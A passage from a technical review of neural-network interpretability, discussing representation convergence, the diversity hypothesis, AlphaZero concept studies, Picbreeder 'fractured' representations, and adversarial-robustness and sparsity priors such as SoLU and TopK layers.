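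Two models can rank an item's neighbours in the same order but place them at different distances. Suppose one model places a beagle at distance 1 from a spaniel, 2 from a wolf and 10 from a car, while another gives 1, 5 and 6. Only in the first model is the wolf much closer to the beagle than the car is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares relations and distances separately, both among close neighbours and across the whole dataset, and concludes that models converge more in how items are related than in how far apart they are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) agrees that models converge but reports that similarity between models is linked to performance only when similarity is measured by comparing neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) observes that four studies of the same models reached conflicting conclusions because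 they used different criteria. It proposes fixing a criterion and measuring how often two independent training runs meet it.

Even full convergence between networks would be little evidence that people can read their features. In both the aligned and the rotated code for features A and B, the points for A alone and B alone lie 1.41 apart, so a measure based on distances or neighbours could not distinguish the readable aligned code from the unreadable rotated one. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between architectures trained with labels, so networks can share features with each other that people do not perceive. Buckner's argument about artifacts implies that agreement between models trained in very different ways is better evidence for natural abstractions.

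### Varied data instead of built-in priors

According to the diversity hypothesis, human-readable features usually appear at a particular level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. The idea came out of a 2020 experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates new levels at random, so a network cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

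The experimenters trained a convolutional network to play a game, then searched the third of its five convolutional layers for combinations of units that tended to be active together. They found combinations that responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and other objects. The game varies at this level of abstraction, because it rearranges a fixed set of objects. The layers below seemed mostly to hold memorised patterns of colour, because the game has few visual patterns, and the layers above held mixtures that were hard to interpret.

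The experimenters tested the hypothesis by varying the number of training levels. They trained two networks at each setting, and two researchers judged how many of eight features in each network were interpretable. The judges considered whether a feature kept responding to the same objects and whether its effect on the network's estimate of success made sense. The table gives averages over both networks and both judges.

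| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the networks completed over 99% of the levels they had trained on, so success in training can't be used to tell which ones have readable features. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took and relied on irrelevant background objects to keep track.

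The judgements were noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The experimenters called the hypothesis "highly unproven". Still, the rise in interpretable features between 1,000 and 10,000 levels is large, and both judges saw it in both networks.

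They also checked that the network used the features they had named. After they edited its weights to weaken its response to buzzsaws, collisions with buzzsaws ended 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the original network raised the figure to 32.20%. The network therefore uses the named feature, but it also has other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis missed.

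The proposed mechanism is that memorised shortcuts work less well on varied data, and features that generalise are easier for people to understand. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is evidence against the second claim, because imperceptible patterns generalised to new photographs. The hypothesis allows for such exceptions, since its "if" half was proposed only as a frequent tendency. More varied data may therefore remove the features that come from memorising without removing every feature that is useful but hard to understand.

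### A curve that rises, dips and may fall

In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger describes a sketch by Olah, who has led much of the research on interpreting individual units, of how interpretability might change as models get stronger. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and use confused ones instead. Still stronger models can express the right concepts, which makes them easier to interpret. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. In his sketch, interpretability keeps improving until about human-level performance, after which the concepts may stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

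Hubinger suspects that the curve falls at the end because unaided people reach the limits of what they can understand, and that people with AI assistance might keep up for longer. Whether or not he is right, the curve implies that post hoc methods will become easier to apply until models reach roughly human level, which would weaken the case for adding priors before then.

Olah has since played down the graph, writing in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a discussion of the dip, that he drew it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition. The observations behind it are informal. A handwritten-digit classifier with no hidden layer is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still.

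Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that language models have a dip. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are easier to interpret with one layer than with many, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. Defenders of the curve can reply that one-layer transformers belong to the easy part at the start and that the large models of the time were still in the dip. This makes the curve hard to refute, because almost any pattern fits it if nobody knows where on the curve a model lies.

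Olah offers several explanations for the dip, and they imply different remedies. If weak models lack the capacity for the right concepts, larger models will fix the problem. If the cause is overfitting, more varied data will help, as it did in CoinRun. If weaker image models have more superposition, their features may be readable once a post hoc method has separated them. Olah thinks the dip has several causes, and that superposition matters most in language models. The upward part of the curve is in doubt, since tests with human participants have found no improvement from scale alone in vision models.

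### Chess, where networks have passed human level

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Any human concepts inside it must therefore come from the game and the training method.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They used probes, which are simple models that try to calculate a concept from a layer's activity. An ordinary chess program can score any position for many of these concepts, such as king safety. If a linear probe can predict those scores on new positions, the layer holds the concept in an accessible form. They repeated the test at different layers and stages of training to trace where and when each concept appeared. According to AI Impacts, they concluded that AlphaZero acquires human chess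 knowledge as it trains.

This strongly supports natural abstractions, because nobody had shown the network these concepts. However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it to choose moves. The method also starts from a list of human concepts, so it cannot find any others.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts not found in human play. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activity, and looked for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from worse alternatives. They kept only directions that were both teachable and new. To test the first, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it began to choose the same moves as AlphaZero. They tested novelty by comparing how well activity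 from AlphaZero's games and activity from human games could account for the direction.

They then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters. Each player first solved a set of positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last round. Four players are too few to show how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than from practice with unusual positions.

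The two studies fit the far end of Olah's curve, where a network has both human concepts and alien ones. They also suggest that people can learn some alien concepts. But the grandmasters were among the few people able to attempt the task, and the evidence that they had learned was that they chose better moves. Someone can choose better moves without being able to state the concept or use it to predict what the network will do elsewhere.

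### One skull, two networks

All these arguments assume that good performance comes from good internal concepts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that behave almost identically but compute their answers in very different ways.

Their examples come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. The site then made random changes to the chosen networks, sometimes adding units or connections, and showed the results. No one set a target, and over many generations visitors found butterflies, apples and a skull.

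Kumar and colleagues converted the network that draws the skull into an equivalent layered one, replaced its weights with random values, and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to draw the same picture. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked the same as the original. Each input is a position on a grid, so a unit's responses to all possible inputs also form a picture, and a reader can see everything the network computes.

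In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of its units compute a pattern not already present in an earlier layer. In the trained network, left-right symmetry appears only at the output, and the 12 layers before it contain fine, irregular patterns.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured when the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces, as when it computes the two sides of a skull separately although they are nearly the same. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect one another. This is clearest in the trained network's apple, where changing a weight to alter the apple's size also alters the stem, and the stem's colour changes with the background. In the bred network, a single weight swings the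 stem around the top of the fruit without changing anything else.

They ran the same test on the skull, moving one weight at a time through a range of values. Some weights in the bred network open the mouth or make one eye wink, while every weight in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that correspond to nothing recognisable. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference in causal terms, as two representations that match on all the observed data but differ when someone intervenes.

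The trained network might contain the same tidy features, but rotated. Kumar and colleagues checked this by redrawing each layer along the directions in which its activity varies most, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, which tests the network regardless of how its layers are rotated, and again only the bred network gave meaningful changes. Networks built entirely from ReLUs looked fractured too. None of these checks would undo superposition. Measures of modularity that work with groups of directions could test for hidden structure more thoroughly.

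### How far the skull generalises

The comparison favours the bred network in one respect, because the target image is that network's own output and so a compact, symmetric solution is certain to exist. A photograph may have no such solution. Training on a single picture also creates little pressure to represent symmetry as a single rule. Learning that rule once might be more efficient for a network trained to draw thousands of skulls, and Kumar and colleagues suggest this as a future experiment.

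The two histories differ in more than gradient descent. Picbreeder started with tiny networks and let them grow, and its units include functions that produce symmetry easily. People also chose which pictures to breed, and Kumar and colleagues note that people find symmetry attractive and tend to pick it early, after which every descendant inherits it. On this reading, people's preferences shaped the bred network at every step, so it did not reach human concepts unaided. An older experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011) suggests that the breeding algorithm alone is not enough. When they used it to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, with no people choosing, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals.

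Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of human visitors. The resulting archive was less varied and evocative than the human one, and its lineages changed in smaller steps. They did not set out to reproduce the quality of the networks' internals, so it remains unknown whether human taste in particular kept the internals of the bred networks tidy.

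Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trace much of the difference to how the units are connected. When they kept the bred network's sparse connections, reset the other weights and trained by gradient descent, they got partly symmetric features. In dense networks, they also repeatedly removed one of any two units in a layer that responded almost identically, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its remaining units visibly more regular. Which connections remain matters more than how many, since standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect.

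Each picture also had a best number of layers, and results worsened quickly with more or fewer. When one network had to draw three different pictures, the readable features disappeared, which is a bad sign for networks that must learn millions of things. Do and colleagues measured quality by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull, so a network could score well by being stable without being readable.

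Do and colleagues also offer a possible explanation, based on counting, for why tidy solutions are rare in oversized networks. In a network of width W that must combine P parts, each layer beyond the minimum divides their upper limit on the share of tidy solutions by W to the power P, which is 1,000 for a width of 10 and three parts. They infer that tidy solutions are nearly certain at the ideal size, but an upper limit cannot show that.

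### A learned preference for regularity

If ordinary training does not produce regular features, a suitable prior might. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up with two of the same authors as the skull paper, added a second network that tries to compress the first one's activity. The first network then minimises

(task loss) + λ · (error of the compressed copy)

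The second network passes each pattern of activity through a layer of only two to four units, so it can copy only patterns with a simple structure. It learns from the patterns it already copies well, because if it learned from the irregular ones it would adapt to them and stop discouraging them. Sheppard and colleagues rescale the activity first, so the main network cannot reduce the copying error just by making its activity smaller.

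On the Picbreeder butterfly, this method gave more symmetric units than ordinary training, but the results varied with the random starting point, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. The clearest results are for division modulo 97, which treats whole numbers as equal if they differ by a multiple of 97. One divided by two is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which counts as 1. Small transformers fit the training examples for this task early but generalise only much later. The best version of the method cut the median time to generalise from 98,000 steps to 8,000. Part of the benefit may come from compression alone, since a second network with fixed random weights also helped in some versions, and in one it cut the median to 33,000 steps. Faster generalisation also does not show that people can understand the trained network.

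### Evidence from language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. Their example is GPT-3, from 2020, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. It seems to have had more than one way of adding, and not all of them worked. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have learned either a single procedure for adding or more special cases that fill the gaps. Its answers would look the same either way, which makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone.

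Studies of networks' internals give mixed results. Researchers found that Claude, Anthropic's language model, added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule of thumb for the sum of a number near 40 and one near 50. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello learned to track the board, but through many narrow rules about particular squares. However, Sheppard and colleagues cite work that found smooth, regular structures for days of the week, colours and counting inside language models. They suggest that models form unified representations of topics on which they have plenty of data, and that their representations stay fractured where data are scarce. This would extend the diversity hypothesis from CoinRun to language, but no one has tested it directly.

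Fracture and unreadability may also be separate problems. Kumar and colleagues call polysemantic units and superposition likely consequences of fracture. Sheppard and colleagues more cautiously say that a representation can be hard to interpret without being bad. Researchers who cannot read a feature have no agreed way to tell whether it is a sound but unfamiliar concept, like those the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, or one piece of a jumble of shortcuts. People might learn an unfamiliar concept with enough effort, but only a change to the training would help with a jumble, which contains no concept to learn.

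## Insensitivity to small input changes as a prior

People don't change their minds about a photograph when every pixel shifts by an amount too small to see. Adversarial training is meant to give a network the same insensitivity by training it on images that an attacker has altered. Researchers developed the method as a defence, but Ilyas and colleagues argue that it is more natural to see it as a prior over features. It stops a network from using features that small changes can reverse, even when those features would improve its predictions.

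### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here L is the loss on image x with label y, and Δ is again the set of permitted changes. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) carry out the inner maximisation by starting from a random small change and adjusting it seven times. Each adjustment moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and they scale the change back if it exceeds the limit. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its correct label. Each adjustment to the image takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly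 eight times as much computation as usual.

If Δ contains only changes that people ignore, the network has to be insensitive to them too, which should push it towards the features people use. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to the use of convolutions.

### The two features again

Ilyas and colleagues solve the robust version of their Gaussian example for an attacker with a limit on the total length of the change. Robust training still learns the correct mean for each feature, but it replaces the variance s² with a larger value r²:

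r² = s²/2 + 1/λ + √( s²/λ + s⁴/4 )

The number λ falls as the attacker's limit grows. When λ is very large, r² is almost equal to s² and the result is the ordinary classifier. When λ is very small, the term 1/λ dominates and all features get nearly the same variance, however reliable they are. The formula becomes exact only with many features, so its use with two features here is only an illustration.

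With λ = 4, feature A's variance rises from 1 to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.71 = 1.46. Feature B's rises from 0.0025 to about 0.276, so the classifier treats B as if its standard deviation were about ten times its actual value. Dividing each mean by its new variance gives weights of 1/1.46 = 0.69 for A and 0.1/0.276 = 0.36 for B.

| | Ordinary training | Robust training, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 1 | 0.69 |
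| Weight of B | 40 | 0.36 |
| Score of a typical positive example | 5 | 0.72 |
| Score after lowering B by 0.2 | −3 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy when an attacker shifts B by 0.2 | 9% | 82.8% |
| Inputs on which A alone gives the same answer | 84% | 99% |

The shift of 0.2 that reversed the ordinary classifier's decision barely changes the robust classifier's score. The last row matters most for interpretability because an explanation that mentions only the visible feature A misdescribes the ordinary classifier but is almost faithful to the robust one. The robust classifier is 13 percentage points less accurate because it makes almost no use of B, the more reliable feature.

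The weights also determine how an image changes when someone alters it to raise the classifier's score. The most efficient change for the ordinary classifier moves B 40 times as far as A, so the result looks like the original image. For the robust classifier, the most efficient change moves A almost twice as far as B, so a visible feature appears.

### How the attacker's limit becomes a penalty

For a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, the inner maximisation has an exact answer, which Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) give in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. If the attacker may move each input by up to ε, the worst change moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score for the correct class by

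ε · (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

This is the L1 penalty, except that it is inside the loss instead of added to it. If the attacker's limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, the score falls by ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This is closer to an L2 penalty, so choosing the limit means choosing a prior.

Chalasani and colleagues show that, on average, training with a limit on each input shrinks the weights of features whose association with the label is weaker than ε. If ε is 0.2, training would push the weight of B (mean 0.1) towards zero, but not the weight of A (mean 1). They also trained convolutional networks on small greyscale images, and one-layer models on tabular data about mushrooms and spam emails. In every case they found a limit at which fewer inputs accounted for most of each answer, with little or no loss of accuracy. An ordinary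 L1 penalty on the weights did almost as well in the one-layer models but much worse in the deep networks, so sparse weights don't seem to explain the effect there.

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They prove that as the data and the network grow, and the limit on the attacker's changes shrinks at a suitable rate, training approaches a classifier with the lowest possible loss. If several classifiers share that loss, training approaches one with low complexity and low average sensitivity to the input. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects the output. When the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, sensitivity is a sum of absolute values, which favours maps with few active pixels.

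In this limiting case, robust training only selects among equally good solutions, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. With a fixed limit, as in the two-feature example, it can also override the data. The proof is for a training objective that Lunk and colleagues call loosely equivalent to adversarial training.

### Turning representations back into images

Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary and robust ResNet-50 networks, mainly on Restricted ImageNet. They looked at the last layer before the output, which has to contain everything the network uses to choose a class. They took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until its representation matched that of the second.

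With the ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked like the first one, although its representation was nearly identical to the second's. Images with almost the same representation can therefore look completely unrelated to a person. With the robust network, the altered photograph looked like the second. This also worked when the starting image was random noise, and when the target belonged to a class that was not in the network's training data.

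A robust network might pass this test only because it has to give nearby images similar representations. To check, Engstrom and colleagues limited how much they could change the first photograph. A small change was enough to match the representation in the ordinary network, but the robust network required a change far larger than any in its training. The prior therefore affects how the network responds to changes much larger than the ones that define it.

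Engstrom and colleagues also altered images to maximise the activity of a single unit. For the ordinary network, this produced patterns that were mostly meaningless to people. For the robust network, it produced recognisable content, such as insect legs or long fish. The content for a given unit was the same across different starting images, and it also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. They did not have to add a preference for natural-looking results, as many explanation methods do, because the prior was already in the network.

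The first test, matching representations, depends only on distances, which a rotation doesn't change, so it cannot show that single units are interpretable. The second test can show this, but it reveals only what activates a unit most, and a polysemantic unit may also respond to other things. The evidence consists largely of pictures that the experimenters judged themselves.

### Lost accuracy and other costs

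Engstrom and colleagues found that robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.01% to 92.39% on Restricted ImageNet, and from 76.13% to 57.90% on the full ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Accuracy under attack rose from 4.74% to 81.91% on Restricted ImageNet and from 0.13% to 35.16% on the full ImageNet. These figures are from 2019, but they show that the prior can reduce accuracy on unaltered images much more on a harder task.

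Gorton and Lewis suggest that some such drawback is unavoidable. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one with sparse activity, so if robustness requires less superposition, the network loses capacity. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews evidence that adversarial training can also widen the gaps in accuracy between classes and make it easier to work out whether a particular example was in the training data.

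### Pixel distance is not human perception

The prior is only as human-like as the set Δ, which is usually defined by distance between pixel values, and people don't judge images by that distance. According to Ilyas and colleagues, training a classifier against changes of limited total length stops it from relying heavily on features that measure similarity very differently from pixel distance.

Engstrom and colleagues allowed changes of length up to 3, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Brightening a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.05 everywhere is a change of length 19, more than six times the limit, though most people would hardly care. Turning three black pixels white is a change of length exactly 3, which people may well notice. The training therefore leaves out many changes that people ignore and includes some that they can see.

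The prior also penalises faint features, whether or not people can understand them. If feature B were average blueness, the classifier would become easier to describe because it had lost a feature anyone could understand.

The link to perception is weaker still outside images. Cresswell says that robust features in other kinds of data don't match patterns people perceive in the way they do in images. The two works cited give this little support, since they demonstrate attacks on reading-comprehension and speech-recognition systems. Chalasani and colleagues found sparser explanations for tabular data, which suggests that some benefits carry over, but a short list of inputs is a smaller benefit than a recognisable feature.

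### Whether robust networks have fewer features

Robust networks might be easier to interpret because they store fewer features, which would leave less superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Elimadi made 30 of the features 30 times as large as the other 70. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 weaker features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

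The design made this outcome likely because the attacker could change an input by a tenth of the average input length, several times the largest value a weak feature could take. The experiment shows that robust training can discard features, but not that the discarded features would have been hard to interpret.

In real classifiers the number of features can also rise. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate an effective number of features, calculated from each feature's share p of the total activity:

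F = exp( −sum of p · log p )

The feature count depends on how evenly activity is spread, so ten equally active features count as ten, while one dominant feature and nine very faint ones count as little more than one. Adversarial training as much as doubled the count in two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features, while the count in deep layers grew up to fourfold.

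This seems to conflict with Gorton and Lewis, who took the better reconstruction of robust ResNet-18 networks as a sign of less superposition. Their networks were trained on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes. Both results could be right if robust training removes features only when the network is short of capacity. The two studies also used different indirect measures, and both depend on the quality of the autoencoders. Either way, a lower feature count cannot be the whole reason robust networks look more readable. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust training may instead replace shortcuts with richer features closer to those people use, but they didn't measure interpretability.

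### Robust training in a language model

Text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly altered pixel, because replacing a word is a large change. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) instead attacked the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a language model uses to represent words. Elimadi took copies of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, and trained them further on the same billion words and word fragments, one copy normally and the others against attacks. In the main comparison, the attacks could move each vector by up to a tenth of the average vector length.

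The main test was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Both copies got more than 99% of the examples right, so any internal differences between them are not due to one having lost the ability. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust copy's activity with 2.65% less error than the ordinary copy's. At the relevant words, 1,196 autoencoder features were active for the robust copy, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary copy.

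Elimadi also measured how many of the model's 32,491 connections were needed to reproduce the behaviour when all the others carried values from a sentence with the names swapped.

| Share of the behaviour reproduced | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy has the smaller circuit only when the circuit must reproduce nearly all of the behaviour. Elimadi tried only certain sizes, so the true minimums may be lower, but the advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared with weaker attacks and with a second collection of text. Simpler representations therefore don't reliably mean smaller circuits. A circuit of 2,000 connections is also far too large to read at a glance.

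Here too, the gain came with a drop in performance. On a second task, which requires the model to complete a date range with a later year, the score fell from 0.671 to 0.442, where 1 is perfect. The justification for the prior is also weaker than for images. People can look at a photograph and confirm that a change is too small to matter, but nobody perceives the numbers that represent a word, and a slightly altered list may not correspond to any word.

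## Sparse activity, in which few units are active at a time

A sparsity prior limits how many features are active at once. Adversarial training discourages features that small changes can reverse, but it doesn't set this limit. The prior in this section applies to the activity of units, whereas sparse weights limit each unit's connections. People's descriptions are usually sparse too. Someone describing a street mentions perhaps a dozen of the thousands of things they could name.

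### Edges from photographs

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) tried to explain why many cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular position, angle and scale. They described a small image patch I as a sum of patterns φ, each multiplied by a coefficient a, and looked for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

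(sum over pixels of (I − a₁φ₁ − a₂φ₂ − …)²) + λ · (sum over i of S(aᵢ/σ))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity spread over many coefficients, with σ as a scaling constant. Taking S(x) = |x| gives the L1 penalty, and S(x) = log(1 + x²) gave similar results. With the log version and σ = 1, two coefficients of 1 receive a total penalty of 2 × log 2 = 1.39, while a single coefficient of 1.41, which has the same sum of squares, receives a penalty of log 3 = 1.10. The corresponding prior treats the coefficients as independent and usually close to zero.

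Learning alternates between two steps. First, the algorithm holds the patterns fixed and finds the best coefficients for each patch. Overlapping patterns compete at this stage, because once one accounts for part of the patch, less is left for the others to represent. The algorithm then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches.

Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns responded to a small area, at one angle and one scale, much as simple cells in the visual cortex do. The patterns' average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with about 2 for the patterns the cells prefer.

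Edges emerge because they can describe photographs with few active coefficients. Suppose a patch contains a line of 16 pixels, each with the value 1. A code with one coefficient per pixel needs 16 active coefficients, and their absolute values add up to 16. A code that has a pattern for the line needs only one coefficient, with a value of 4 if every pattern is scaled to Euclidean length 1. A code made of waves that stretch across the whole patch also needs many active coefficients to build one sharp edge.

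Principal components analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, does produce such waves. It relies on correlations between pairs of pixels, which carry almost no information about where the edges are. Olshausen and Field note that the components look the same even after a photograph is scrambled in a way that destroys its edges but preserves these correlations.

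Olshausen and Field also ran their algorithm on artificial images. It recovered single pixels from images built of isolated bright pixels, and waves from images built of waves. The edges therefore come from the photographs as well as the prior. In these tests, sparsity recovered the true components of the data, but they had built the images so that each component appeared rarely and independently of the others. Edges are also much simpler than most human concepts, and they left the later stages of vision as an open problem.

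### Large activations that suppress small ones

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a similar preference into language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feedforward layers, whose units are often polysemantic. Each feedforward unit normally applies a fixed function to its own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced this function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

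SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax raises e to the power of each value in the layer and divides by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. Multiplying each value by its share makes each unit's output depend on the other units, and large values suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature also keeps more of its strength if it has a unit to itself than if it is spread across several. The inputs (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, but their outputs have lengths 1.42 and 0.5.

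Elhage and colleagues trained two models at each of five sizes, one with SoLU and one without, and sampled 60 units from each model. For each unit, team members spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They marked the unit interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable units from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion weights, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five units out of 60 that could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that large models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

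On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the loss by adding a layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, after each SoLU, but this also undoes much of the prior. Softmax divides every unit's value by the same total, and the normalisation cancels any factor that all units share, so the next layer receives the same values as if each unit had computed x · eˣ without competition. Only the steep growth of eˣ still favours a few large values. The normalisation also helps interpretability by itself, since a 16-layer model that had it but lacked SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

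Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU shrinks features spread over many units until they are nearly invisible to anyone inspecting the units, and that the normalisation then restores them for the rest of the network. To check, one team member took a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the normalisation than before it. This was an informal, unblinded check of one unit, but it matched the team's impression of many others. The recovery in performance is also what one would expect if the model needs superposition and the normalisation makes it possible again.

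The hidden features make the ratings less impressive. Evaluators saw only strong activations, which SoLU makes easier to interpret. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they became more pessimistic about this measure, because a unit can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. SoLU helped them identify many features, especially in the first feedforward layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. But someone who looked only at SoLU activity could think they understood a layer while missing much of what it computes.

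### Keeping only the largest activations

A stricter prior sets all but the k largest activations to zero, so no faint activity remains for a later step to restore. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to every layer of a transformer except the last two. They kept 64 of the 1,024 or 2,048 values that each layer passes on, and phased the rule in over the first fifth of training. The table compares three of their models, each with 2,048 units per layer. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words or word pieces a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

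| | Dense, 8 layers | Dense, 24 layers | TopK, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text | 11.22 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 31.9% | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 58.1% | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 32.8% | 37.5% | 27.9% |

Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences in accuracy as just a few points, which is true of some tests, but the ARC-Easy score halved. Random guessing on that test would give about 25%. The sparse model also predicts text slightly worse than a dense model with a third as many layers. Allowing more active units helped little in a smaller model, where raising k from 64 to 512, half of all units, lowered perplexity only from 16.13 to 15.81. The dense version reached 14.67.

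In return, units became more selective. Takahashi and colleagues measured how widely each unit's average activity was spread over the 32,000 items in the model's vocabulary. The entropy of this spread was 6 to 7 in the TopK layers and 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers of the dense models. With natural logarithms, the first range corresponds to even activity over about 400 to 1,100 items and the second to more than 10,000. Some of this drop is almost automatic. If each unit responded to an arbitrary sixteenth of the vocabulary, entropy would fall by log 16, or about 2.8, without the unit becoming any easier to describe.

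A second measure, meant to show whether the words that activate a unit are related in meaning, also fell, from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. But it measures how much the similarities between those words vary, so a set of equally unrelated words would also score low. Takahashi and colleagues did not ask people to rate the units.

Their interventions are more informative. They labelled a unit "work" based on the words that activated it, then increased its activity while the model continued "Once upon a time". The model wrote about a power plant and challenging projects. Increasing the activity of a "number" unit produced a nearly meaningless stream of number words. The "work" unit also kept its meaning across nearly all layers by the end of training, so the experimenters could follow its development from the first steps. These are a few chosen examples, but they show that single units can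 have the effects their labels suggest.

### The same prior applied afterwards

A sparse autoencoder gives a sparse description of a network that has already been trained. Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. The 64 values in a TopK layer meet this condition because later layers receive nothing else from it. The items in an autoencoder's dictionary do not, because the network runs on the original activity h, which the autoencoder only approximates.

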